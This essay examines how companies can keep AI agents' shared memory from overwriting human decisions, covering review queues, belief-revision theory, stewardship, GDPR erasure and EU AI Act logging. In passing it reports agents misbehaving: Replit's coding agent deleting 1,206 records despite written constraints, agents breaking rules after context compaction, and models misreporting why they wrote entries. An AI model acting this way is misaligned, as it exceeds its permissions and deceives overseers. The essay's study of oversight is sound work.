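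*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI, but fewer than 30% of those from operators of agent fleets. Only about half of these operators' pull requests had a review even before such agents were in use, so the agents explain only part of the gap.

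A company can reduce the number of flags before its stewards start to skim. The second automatic check described earlier would leave about 27 flags a week, which take 1 hour and 48 minutes to review. Grouping related flags also saves time. If the sales guide causes five flags against the refund rule, the finance lead can read the guide once and decide on them together, provided she sees all five. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of what people no longer read.

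The company can check whether the stewards are still reading carefully by planting a few contradictory edits in the queue. The server discards these edits whatever the ruling, so an approval does no damage. If the stewards approve three out of ten, the company knows they need fewer flags, more time or a clearer screen.

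## Changing a human decision that is out of date

Protecting a decision also protects any mistake in it. Suppose the finance lead misread the loan agreement in January, and the bank actually deducts only refunds paid in cash, not store credit. Her rule was wrong from the start, but it is human-verified, so the agent is not allowed to correct it. Colleagues build forecasts and report templates on the rule, which makes it harder to change. Other decisions are right at first and become wrong when a law, a contract or the business changes. If the person who made a decision leaves the company, nobody answers the proposals in their queue.

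### When the human entry shouldn't win

A company could let human entries always take precedence. In May, this rule correctly keeps the finance lead's entry over the sales department's guide. Suppose that in September an accounting body publishes a new standard, also invented, which requires annual accounts from 2027 on to show revenue before refunds and list the refunds on a separate line. The agent reads the standard and proposes a change. If the finance lead's entry always takes precedence, the 2027 accounts will break the standard. If the newest document does, the monthly report to the bank will be wrong, because the loan agreement still defines revenue net of refunds. The finance lead needs to limit her existing rule to the bank reports and make a new one for the annual accounts.

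People with authority over the company's accounts wrote the standard, and the agent only found it, so this isn't really a conflict between a person and an agent.

When two people decide differently, the rule doesn't determine which decision stands. Often the two decisions have different purposes, or one of the people had no authority over the subject. But suppose the company buys a competitor whose own finance lead decided that revenue includes refunds, and the group now publishes a joint report. If the latest human entry won, the definition would depend on which finance lead had edited the page last. Neither can overrule the other, so the chief financial officer, to whom both report, has to decide. Until she does, the group report can give the two companies' figures separately.

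### Giving up the least entrenched belief

Logicians have a theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) introduces the problem with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements must be removed, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

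The best-known theory is AGM, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from them. There are three ways to change K:

| Operation | Notation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | K + p | Add the sentence p and everything that follows from it together with K |
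| Contraction | K ÷ p | Give up p, and enough other sentences that the rest no longer implies it |
| Revision | K ∗ p | Add p and give up enough to keep the set consistent |

Revising a set of beliefs K to accept p means first giving up ¬p (contraction) and then adding p (expansion): K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

A change should lose as little information as possible. This loss is hard to measure, so Gärdenfors ranks sentences by their *epistemic entrenchment*, roughly their importance for planning and reasoning, and removes the least entrenched first. In Hans Rott's simple version of the test, a sentence q stays when p is removed only if q ranks higher than p.

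Suppose the knowledge base contains the refund rule, a sales total of €100,000 for February and returns of €8,000. February's revenue is then €92,000, but an auditor establishes that it was €100,000. If the returns figure ranks lowest, the program removes it, and someone may discover that those returns belong to March. If the refund rule ranks lowest, the program removes the rule. Both results are consistent, so the ranking alone determines which one the program produces.

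A high rank protects the refund rule only in indirect conflicts like this one. Under one of the AGM postulates, a revision always accepts the new sentence. If the agent revises its beliefs with "reported revenue includes refunds", it must drop the finance lead's rule, however entrenched that rule is, because the two contradict each other. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Ferme and colleagues, 2001) develops versions of the theory that can reject the new sentence. A knowledge base that refuses an agent's edits to protected entries needs one of these versions. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, *radical revision*, which makes a new belief permanent by ruling out every possibility in which it is false. A company that never reopened a human decision would be making that decision permanent in the same way.

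### Entrenchment and authority

Entrenchment doesn't show who has the authority to decide. In AGM, two sentences with the same logical content have the same effect, so the finance lead's rule and an agent's copy of it are the same belief. Gärdenfors describes this as a *coherence* approach, in which a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as it fits with the others. But a decision like the refund rule is binding only if someone with authority made it. AGM also describes a single reasoner. According to *From Doyle to AGM*, settings with several reasoners need ways to combine beliefs, resolve conflicts and weigh the reliability of sources, which the original theory doesn't cover.

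A company can supply a ranking based on authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* notes that two of AGM's founders had previously studied changes in legal codes. *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981) showed how ranking the provisions of a code can resolve its contradictions. The ranking can also settle which provisions to give up when there are several ways to repeal something. The accounting standard would rank above the finance lead's rules, and her rules above the agent's notes.

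Their rankings are partial, so some pairs of provisions have no order. Epistemic entrenchment, by contrast, requires any two sentences to be comparable. A partial ranking fits a company better, since neither of the two finance leads outranks the other. The order can also depend on the subject. For example, the head of sales may have the final say on commissions but not on reported revenue. When the ranking does not order two decisions, a person has to choose between them.

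These methods can work in practice. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) cites Kumiho, a memory system for agents that follows the AGM postulates. A company using such a system would still have to specify who may decide what.

### Finding what depended on a reason

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, which stores each belief with its justifications, the other beliefs it rests on. When a belief loses its last justification, the program marks it as unsupported and checks everything that rested on it. Beliefs that have another intact justification stay. *PACMI* (2026) explains that a 1986 version by Johan de Kleer can keep several sets of assumptions side by side. For example, the program could show February's revenue as €92,000 if the refund rule applies and €100,000 if it doesn't.

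The refund rule depends on the loan agreement, and the forecasts and report templates depend on the rule. If the bank rewrites the agreement, the program can follow these links and list everything affected. But it shouldn't turn off the rule the way it would turn off an unsupported belief, because the finance lead may want to keep the rule for another reason, such as making the 2027 figures comparable with those for 2026.

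This method misses the change in the accounting standard. The loan agreement hasn't changed, so the recorded reason still holds and the program reports nothing. The program could have caught the change only if the finance lead had written in January that her rule also assumed the accounting standards of the time, and people often don't record assumptions they take for granted.

Doyle's program worked with links that someone had already specified, but in a knowledge base written in ordinary language, an LLM has to infer many of them. *TRACE* (2026) does this in two steps. A scanner proposes many pairs in which a newer entry might invalidate an older one. A verifier then reads the original observations in order and judges whether the older entry can still be current. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate an itinerary, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't.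 Both steps depend on a model's judgment, so the system may miss some links.

In *TRACE*, invalidating the older entry doesn't approve the newer one. If the refund rule lapsed, the sales department's definition would still need approval from someone with authority over reported revenue.

The recorded reasons can also be wrong. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that truth maintenance assumes correct justifications, while a language model may misreport why it wrote something. The paper proposes checking a reported reason by removing the evidence and testing whether the model would still produce the entry. For example, a company can remove the refund rule from a copy of the knowledge base and have the agent prepare the 2027 forecast again. If the forecast stays the same over several runs, it probably didn't depend on the rule.

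### Letting contrary evidence build up

Evidence against a decision can also arrive in small pieces, none of which seems strong enough to overturn it. Stefan Miteski designed the system in *Memory as Metabolism*, published in April 2026, to deal with this problem. If a program compares each new entry with the established ones as soon as it arrives, it may reject every contradiction individually and never change its mind. His system therefore delays the comparison:

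1. New entries go into a buffer after a quick check for garbage and duplicates.
2. On a schedule, for example every night, the program compares the buffered entries with each other and then with the wiki.
3. A single contradiction normally waits in the buffer. Entries that contradict the wiki but support each other can form a *minority branch*, which stays open over several nights.
4. If the branch gains enough support, the program adopts its version and gradually retires the established entry to an archive.
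5. Once a month or less often, an audit temporarily removes the most protected entries and reruns questions that used them. If the answers get worse, the program restores the entry. If they stay the same, it reduces the entry's protection, and if they improve, it archives the entry.

An entry's protection, which Miteski calls *memory gravity*, depends on how many other entries refer to it and how much would break without it. In his worked example, three entries that contradict an established one form a branch on the first night. Two more arrive by the next run, and the five together are enough to replace the established entry.

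Miteski prefers automation because it is faster and because his single user has no colleagues to coordinate with. He describes his paper as a vision paper, and he hasn't built or tested the system. He leaves open how much support a branch needs and how many nights it should wait. One of his proposed tests is to compare the system's answers to the same questions with and without minority branches. He also warns that the mechanism is "anti-entrenchment, not truth-guaranteeing", because mistaken entries can support each other.

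On the revenue page, counting supporting entries could lead to mistakes in both directions. Copies of a single source could outweigh the refund rule, as with Akhtar and Freeman's scores, if, for example, colleagues repeated the sales guide's definition in a slide deck and a training quiz. But the accounting standard would wait in the buffer by default because it is a single document. Miteski allows an exception for highly trusted sources and suggests giving more weight to diverse sources, but doesn't explain how either would work. For department wikis, he writes that the system would have to treat formal authority as a separate signal from the number of references.

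### Automated consolidation or human approval

The main argument for human approval is that evidence alone doesn't change a decision. A finance lead who looks at the guide, the deck and the quiz may also notice that they all came from the same source. If she approves a change, colleagues know whom to ask about it.

Miteski would reply that people defend established views. He cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described how researchers treat anomalies as exceptions until enough accumulate to cause a crisis. A finance lead can do the same with her own rule. If she rejects one proposal a week for five weeks, she may never consider what the five have in common. Waiting for her also means that every report sent in the meantime uses the old rule.

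Defenders of approval can answer that automation has the same bias. Miteski concedes that a false entry becomes more protected if many other entries come to depend on it before anyone notices the error. His audit is supposed to find such entries, but it can fail if the test questions are too narrow. For example, removing the refund rule might not change any of the answers, and the audit would then reduce the rule's protection.

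Requiring the steward's approval is better for decisions that bind a company, but Miteski is right that contrary evidence should not be rejected one piece at a time. The program can collect and group this evidence as he suggests, then present it all to the steward, who decides whether to replace the entry. His fully automated version suits the agent's own notes better, or a personal wiki whose owner can easily reverse a mistake.

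### A procedure for reopening decisions

*Reopening* a decision means asking someone with authority to reconsider it. The decision stays in force until that person answers. The table shows what could reopen or end the refund rule.

| Event | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The review date arrives | 14 January 2027 | The finance lead confirms, changes or ends the rule. If she doesn't answer, it stays in force and the question goes to her manager. |
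| A recorded condition changes | The bank changes its definition of revenue, or an accounting body publishes a new standard on revenue | The rule reopens immediately. |
| A lapse condition occurs | The company repays the loan | The rule ends once a person has confirmed the repayment. |
| The steward has rejected several challenges | Three independent sources contradict the rule within a quarter | A second person with authority sees all three together. |

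Review dates catch changes that nobody anticipated, but they can come too late. The refund rule's review date is two weeks after the new standard takes effect. The recorded condition would have reopened the rule in September, in time to prepare the 2027 accounts.

A lapse condition should be an event that people can verify, such as the repayment of a loan. An agent may report the event, but a person has to confirm it, since otherwise a mistaken report could end the rule. Once the rule ends, the company has no rule for reported revenue, so the reporting program should hold the next report and request a decision from a person rather than use whichever definition its search finds.

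When counting rejected challenges, the company should treat copies as one source, so the guide, the deck and the quiz together count once. The right threshold for reopening a decision depends on the number of false alarms. In the earlier example, the detector raised 49 false alarms a week, or 637 in a quarter. If these were spread at random over 400 decisions, about 86 decisions would receive three or more. With the second automatic check, which leaves about 10 false alarms a week, only about two would. False alarms probably cluster on subjects such as revenue, so the company should adjust the threshold once it sees how many decisions reopen. Someone other than the steward should review the reopened decisions, because the steward has already rejected the same challenge several times.

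Only a person with equal or greater authority over the subject may supersede a decision. The finance lead's successor has equal authority, and so does a deputy if the company has granted it. The new entry needs a start date, a reason and a link to the old one. Superseded records stay available in *PACMI* because the old entry remains the right answer to questions about the past. Someone who asks in 2028 how the company calculated revenue in 2026 should still get the original refund rule.

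The last step is to check the entries that depended on the old decision. Suppose the finance lead limits the refund rule to reports for the bank and adds a rule that follows the standard for annual accounts from 2027 on. The check might produce this list:

| Entry | What to do |
|---|---|
| Template for the monthly bank report | Leave it unchanged |
| Template for the annual accounts | Add a line for refunds before the 2027 accounts |
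| Annual accounts for 2026 | Keep the figures, with a link to the old rule |
| Forecast for the 2027 accounts | Recalculate it |
| Agent's note that "revenue is net of refunds" | Replace it with links to both rules |
| Rule on sales commissions | Leave it unchanged, because neither rule covers it |

The program can find some of these entries by following recorded links, but agents don't record every dependency, so it should also search for the old rule's wording. Copies may also exist outside the knowledge base. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs can be spread across its stored memory, retrieved text, summaries and the model's own parameters. The company should ask a fresh agent what revenue means in the bank report and in the annual accounts, and compare the answers with the new rules.

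If the list is long, the company doesn't have to check every entry on the same day. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes Adapton, a method that marks results as out of date when something they depend on changes, and updates them when someone next needs them. The company can likewise mark all the affected entries as unchecked and review each before its next use. The paper also recommends keeping a record of unresolved checks, so that a later revision doesn't hide them. Withholding every entry until all its sources have passed a check would be safer, but it could delay correct updates. That delay is acceptable for the annual accounts, which go to outsiders, but an internal forecast can carry a warning in the meantime.

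## Governing memories that last for years

The company can reopen the refund rule in 2027 only if it still knows who has authority over reported revenue. By then the finance lead may have left, and a different model may run the nightly maintenance. Some entries will also contain personal data that customers or employees can ask the company to erase, and erasing it conflicts with keeping every old version.

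### Who controls a shared memory

The person who runs the software usually isn't the one who should decide what the entries say. Databricks, which sells data storage and analysis software, offers a memory service in which only a store's creator or a workspace administrator can grant access, according to its *Agent memory*. The creator is probably an engineer. If the finance decisions were in such a store, the finance lead would have to ask the engineer to keep the agent out, and the engineer could let it back in without telling her.

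Each Databricks entry has a field for the person or group it belongs to, but this field doesn't control access. Anyone with access to a store can read and change all its entries. To apply stricter rules to the finance lead's decisions, the company would have to keep those decisions in a separate store.

It also has to decide who has which powers, because the software won't. For the refund rule, the division could look like this:

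| Role | Who holds it | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Steward | The finance lead | Accepts or rejects changes to the revenue rules |
| Appointer | The chief financial officer | Appoints and replaces stewards, and settles disputes between them |
| Administrator | An engineer | Creates stores and accounts, and carries out changes to permissions |
| Operator | The data team | Schedules the agent, chooses its model and tools, and answers for its routine edits |

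Lifting protection from an entry lets the agent change it without asking. The finance lead can revise her own rule without lifting protection, but the company may need to lift it when it moves to new software and a program has to convert every entry. The steward should then request this, and the administrator should lift protection for a fixed period. Afterwards, a program can compare the hashes to confirm that the conversion changed nothing. An administrator may be able to bypass this procedure, so the log of permission changes should be stored where the administrator can't edit it.

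Withdrawing permission can take time because Anthropic doesn't let developers detach a memory store from a running session. If the finance lead finds at night that the agent has write access to her rules, someone probably has to stop the session.

### When a steward leaves

The server accepts changes to the refund rule only from account 0417, which belongs to the finance lead. When she leaves and the company closes her account, nobody can approve a proposed change. The company should therefore attach the right to approve changes to her role and keep a dated list of the people who have held that role. Her successor can then supersede the rule, and the record will still name the person who made it. The successor becomes a verifier only after reading the rule and confirming it herself.

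Until the company fills the post, the rules stay in force and proposals go to the chief financial officer. A weekly check for protected entries without an active steward would catch unreported departures and departments that no longer exist.

The finance lead also knows things she never wrote down, such as her assumption that accounting standards would stay the same. If she has made 40 revenue rules and spends four minutes on each with her successor, they can add the missing reasons in less than three hours. After she leaves, some of those reasons may be impossible to recover.

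Decisions can also become hard to find when software files them under a person's name. An agent deployed with Databricks' command-line tool records the signed-in user's email address as the owner of each memory, and each search covers only one owner's memories. If the finance lead had told such an agent about the refund rule in a chat, her successor's agent wouldn't find it. Filing the rule under a shared key for the finance team avoids this.

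A store can also fill up, because Anthropic limits each one to 10,000 memories and nobody can add more once it reaches that limit. Four hundred decisions, each superseded once a year, would produce only 4,400 entries in ten years, but an agent that keeps its notes in the same store could fill the rest. Anthropic suggests deleting or condensing old entries, but that can erase decisions. It also suggests starting a new store and attaching the old one as read-only, which is safer.

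### A mandate outside the agent's memory

In an opinion article for the Indian newspaper Mint, a technology consultant and venture capitalist describes agents whose behavior changes through ordinary use. For example, someone mentions a budget once, and months later the agent chooses the cheapest supplier by default. Nobody decided on that policy, and the agent may still pass every quarterly review.

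The article proposes a *charter*, a mandate stored outside the agent's memory. If the charter and the memory conflict, the charter prevails and the conflict serves as an early warning. The company also sets aside some of the agent's original tasks and repeatedly grades its work on them. When an agent has drifted too far, its replacement inherits the charter and the lessons from those tests, but not necessarily the old agent's habits.

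The strongest evidence in the article comes from research on compaction across 1,323 test episodes and seven model families. Agents broke no constraints while the full text was in their context. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, and it reached 59% for some models. This is a good reason to store rules where no summarizer can rewrite them.

But a charter can go out of date, as the refund rule did after the new accounting standard. The warning has to reach someone who can change the charter, so the charter needs a steward and review dates, like any other decision.

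Drift may also never create a contradiction that a program can detect. If the charter tells the agent to choose suitable suppliers, always choosing the cheapest doesn't contradict its wording. The tests would reveal the habit only if one of them included a case where the cheapest supplier was a bad choice.

The agent still has to read the charter, which puts the text back into the context that compaction shortens. Software can reinsert the text after each compaction, but a model can violate an instruction even when its context contains the full text. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an entrepreneur who wrote his main constraints in capital letters while building a database with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives.

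Huang's explanation is that people authorize tasks, software controls single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A series of permitted steps can therefore end in a result that nobody authorized. The essay describes a proposal from Google DeepMind to assign a task only if a program can verify its outcome. This would work for the refund rule, because a program can check the revenue figure in each draft report, but not for a mandate to choose suitable suppliers, because no calculation can check whether a supplier is suitable.

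The Mint article also argues that the firm that improves a model shouldn't also check whether it still follows the client's mandate, and recommends Indian IT companies for that job. Independence is valuable, but an internal auditor could provide much of it.

For the refund rule, a separate store of decisions that overrides the agent's notes already serves most of the purposes the article proposes for a charter. Held-back tasks are most useful when the model changes. The data team can run the old and new models on copies of the same knowledge base and compare the reports before switching.

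### Erasing part of the history

The only personal data in the refund rule is its author's name, but other decisions contain more. Suppose that in March 2026 the finance lead approves a late refund for a customer, Jonas Keller, and writes: "Refund Jonas Keller although the deadline has passed; he was in hospital." Two years later, Keller asks the company to erase the note.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives him two relevant rights. Under Article 16, which the UK kept in its own version of the law, people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected "without undue delay" and can have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own (Mishcon de Reya's *Right to rectification*). Under Article 17, a company must erase personal data on several grounds, including when it no longer needs the data for the purpose it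 collected them for, or when the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis (Mishcon de Reya's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*).

The right to erasure has exceptions. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists several, including for data a company needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend legal claims. The company may have to keep its record of the payment to Keller for tax purposes, but it would struggle to justify keeping the reason for his delay. If the finance lead asked the company to remove her name from the refund rule, it could probably refuse for as long as it might have to prove who set the rule. The exceptions depend on why the company needs the data, so an entry isn't exempt just because it records a human decision.

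An append-only history suits some of these duties. Keller's own statement can go into a new entry that points to the old one. A correction is harder because the false statement stays readable after a new entry supersedes it. Erasure isn't possible, because nobody can remove anything from the history.

Redaction is a compromise, since it removes the content of an old version and keeps the fact that the version existed. On Anthropic's service, a developer can't redact the current version of a memory, so the procedure has two steps:

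1. Write a new version without the personal data, such as "Late refund approved as an exception", or delete the memory.
2. Redact each earlier version that contains the data.

The history still shows who changed the memory and when, but according to Anthropic's technical reference, the redacted versions no longer have any text, file path, size or hash. Removing the path matters because a file name may include "keller", and without the hash, nobody can use it to check a guess at the deleted text. A company that keeps its own hashes and signatures has to remove those too. Afterwards, nobody can prove what the finance lead originally wrote, so the new entry should preserve as much of her decision as possible without identifying Keller.

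Archiving a store can make personal data harder to remove. Redacting a current entry first requires writing a new version or deleting the entry, but an archived store stays read-only. The company may then have to delete the whole store, including decisions unrelated to Keller. It is safer to remove personal data before archiving, or to keep decisions about individual people in a separate store. Git also makes removal difficult because each version's identifier depends on the versions before it, so removing a sentence from the history changes every later identifier.

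### What remains in summaries

By the time Keller asks for erasure, the agent may have copied his case into a monthly summary, a note on refund exceptions and a reply to a colleague. Joël Parfait Kuate, writing on the French site Decideo, notes that deleting a source doesn't remove the text that agents have derived from it. He proposes storing links from each document to the summaries, memories and answers based on it, much like the justifications in a truth maintenance system. When the document changes, the system marks these derived texts as invalid, and the company can delete, quarantine or revise each one.

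Kuate also suggests testing a system by changing a source and measuring how long it takes for every dependent memory to change its status. He imagines a system that processes 10,000 documents a month. If 8% of them change and a quarter of those have led to a stored memory, 200 memories a month need to be reviewed. A contract could require the system to pass on 99% of invalidations within five minutes, though Kuate stresses that he chose this figure as an example and nobody has shown that a system can meet it.

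Individual ChatGPT users have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove something completely, a user has to delete both, then check for it in the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete it from the original source.

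A summary can also legitimately remain after the original entry is erased. Suppose the agent has generalized Keller's case into "Approve late refunds after a hospital stay". This sentence doesn't identify him, so the company can probably keep it. But the finance lead approved only one exception, and erasing the original entry removes the evidence of that. Before erasing an entry, the steward should check what the agent has derived from it, and either adopt the general rule as her own decision or delete it.

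Kuate connects these problems with existing security guidance. The 2026 list of risks for AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning". The category doesn't measure how often this happens to companies, and the sales department's guide isn't an example of it, since its author was honest. Kuate draws on a network security guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, for the principle of checking access every time. If an employee loses the right to read certain contracts, the agent shouldn't answer her questions from a summary of them. He also cites NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI, which encourages companies to manage risks over a system's whole life but doesn't certify any particular design.

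### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which would normally include an agent that screens job applicants but almost certainly not the revenue page. A head of recruitment might decide that career breaks must not count against applicants, and the screening agent's next consolidation might then drop that rule.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified the results.

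Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. In the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, they must be able to interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use such systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months.

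These duties apply later than many guides state. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, for example, was written for a deadline of 2 August 2026. In a regulation of 8 July 2026, the European Union postponed them:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
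| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, if already in use |

Neither article mentions an agent's memory. The recruitment agent's log could contain every ranking of applicants and still omit the edit that removed the rule on career breaks. Article 12 arguably covers the edit, because the edit helps to identify a risk. It is also unclear when changes in memory amount to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that planned for the agent to learn might claim to have planned for all of the agent's edits.

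The six-month minimum is short for decisions that last for years. If the agent drops the rule in January and a rejected applicant complains in September, the log may be gone. Anthropic guarantees old memory versions for only 30 days, so a company that relied on those versions as its log would have to export them to meet the minimum.

Article 14 also doesn't specify what a person has to oversee. Huang objects that because it sets no level of oversight, a reviewer could approve 47 operations without seeing what they lead to. For the recruitment agent, checking individual rankings may not reveal a missing rule, but comparing the results of applicants with and without career breaks could. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and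 AI work together. It proposes also logging transfers of authority, moments of human oversight, and the owner of each final decision. Courts don't have to accept this interpretation of the law.

### What vendors let people control

The table compares three services as their makers documented them in late 2026.

| | See | Correct | Lock | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's memory stores | All entries and the versions still on file | Edit or delete any entry | A whole store | Write an old version back by hand |
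| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details, and some of the sources behind an answer | Edit or delete saved memories, or enter a correction | No lock on single entries | Version history on some plans |
| Databricks | All entries, listed or searched by owner | Edit or delete any entry | Access to a whole store | No version history documented |

Administrators mostly decide whether people can use memory at all. ChatGPT workspace owners manage memory settings and permissions for each role. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the improved version of memory is off until an administrator makes it available. MemOS's *Claude Made Memory Editable. Production Agents Still Need a Governed Memory Layer* reports that users of Anthropic's Claude app have been able to edit or delete remembered topics since August 2026, and that memory is off by default for Team and Enterprise customers. MemOS sells memory software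 and argues that companies need more than these settings, but the details of the update come from Anthropic's release notes.

None of the three services documents a way to mark a single entry as a human decision that automatic updates must respect. Databricks warns that its memory pipeline, which distils entries from conversations, can rewrite, merge, split or delete entries that an agent saved earlier. A read-only store on Anthropic's service protects all its entries, whoever wrote them.

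OpenAI comes closest for individual users. It recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, because they stay until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change. But ChatGPT can also save memories without being asked, so a saved memory isn't necessarily something the user decided. Custom instructions are more clearly the user's decisions, since users write them directly and OpenAI treats them as separate from memory. They resemble a small charter, although OpenAI's guide to memory doesn't specify which takes precedence when custom instructions and memories conflict.

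### Who answers for an altered decision

Suppose the refund rule changes in May despite all these measures, and the June report to the bank shows €100,000 instead of €92,000. The bank will hold the company responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the paper on interaction traces uses as an example, a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Someone at the company then has to find out whose action led to the wrong figure. Many companies apparently couldn't do this. Huang cites a figure that only 28% of companies can reliably connect an agent's actions to a responsible person.

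| Question | What the record has to show |
|---|---|
| Which definition did the agent use? | The version it read while preparing the report |
| Who changed the definition? | The account that made the edit and, if it was an agent, the team that ran it |
| Who approved the change? | The approver, their authority on that day, and what they saw on the screen |
| Did anyone receive a warning? | The flag, its recipient and the ruling |
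| Why could the agent write there? | The last change to its permissions, with the people who requested and made it |
| Who released the report? | The person who signed it |

Version histories answer only the second question, because they record changes rather than reads. On Anthropic's service, the session's event stream records the agent's reads, so the company should keep that stream too. Otherwise, the company can show that the page was wrong in June but not that the agent used it.

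Depending on the answers, different people may be responsible. If a deputy approved the change after seeing both definitions and the €8,000 difference, he is answerable for the ruling. If the screen showed him only that one line would change, the team that designed the screen shares the responsibility. If nobody approved anything because an engineer had given the agent write access during a software migration and forgotten to withdraw it, the cause can be found only in the permissions log. If the finance lead left a flag unanswered while the old rule stayed in force, she didn't cause the error.

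As evidence of oversight, IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends a named reviewer with the authority to decide, the event that should make that person intervene, a route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove that anyone exercised oversight. The law firm DLA Piper adds that companies should record and analyse the cases in which people override the system. If the finance lead has rejected the same change four times since February, for example, the data team has reason to expect a fifth attempt.

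Someone also has to correct the report. Kuate separates repairing the memory from repairing the decisions that people based on it, and repairing the decisions needs its own procedure. After restoring the refund rule, the finance lead has to identify every report that used the wrong definition, send the bank the right figures, and record the correction next to the original report. The wrong figure should stay on file because the bank relied on it.
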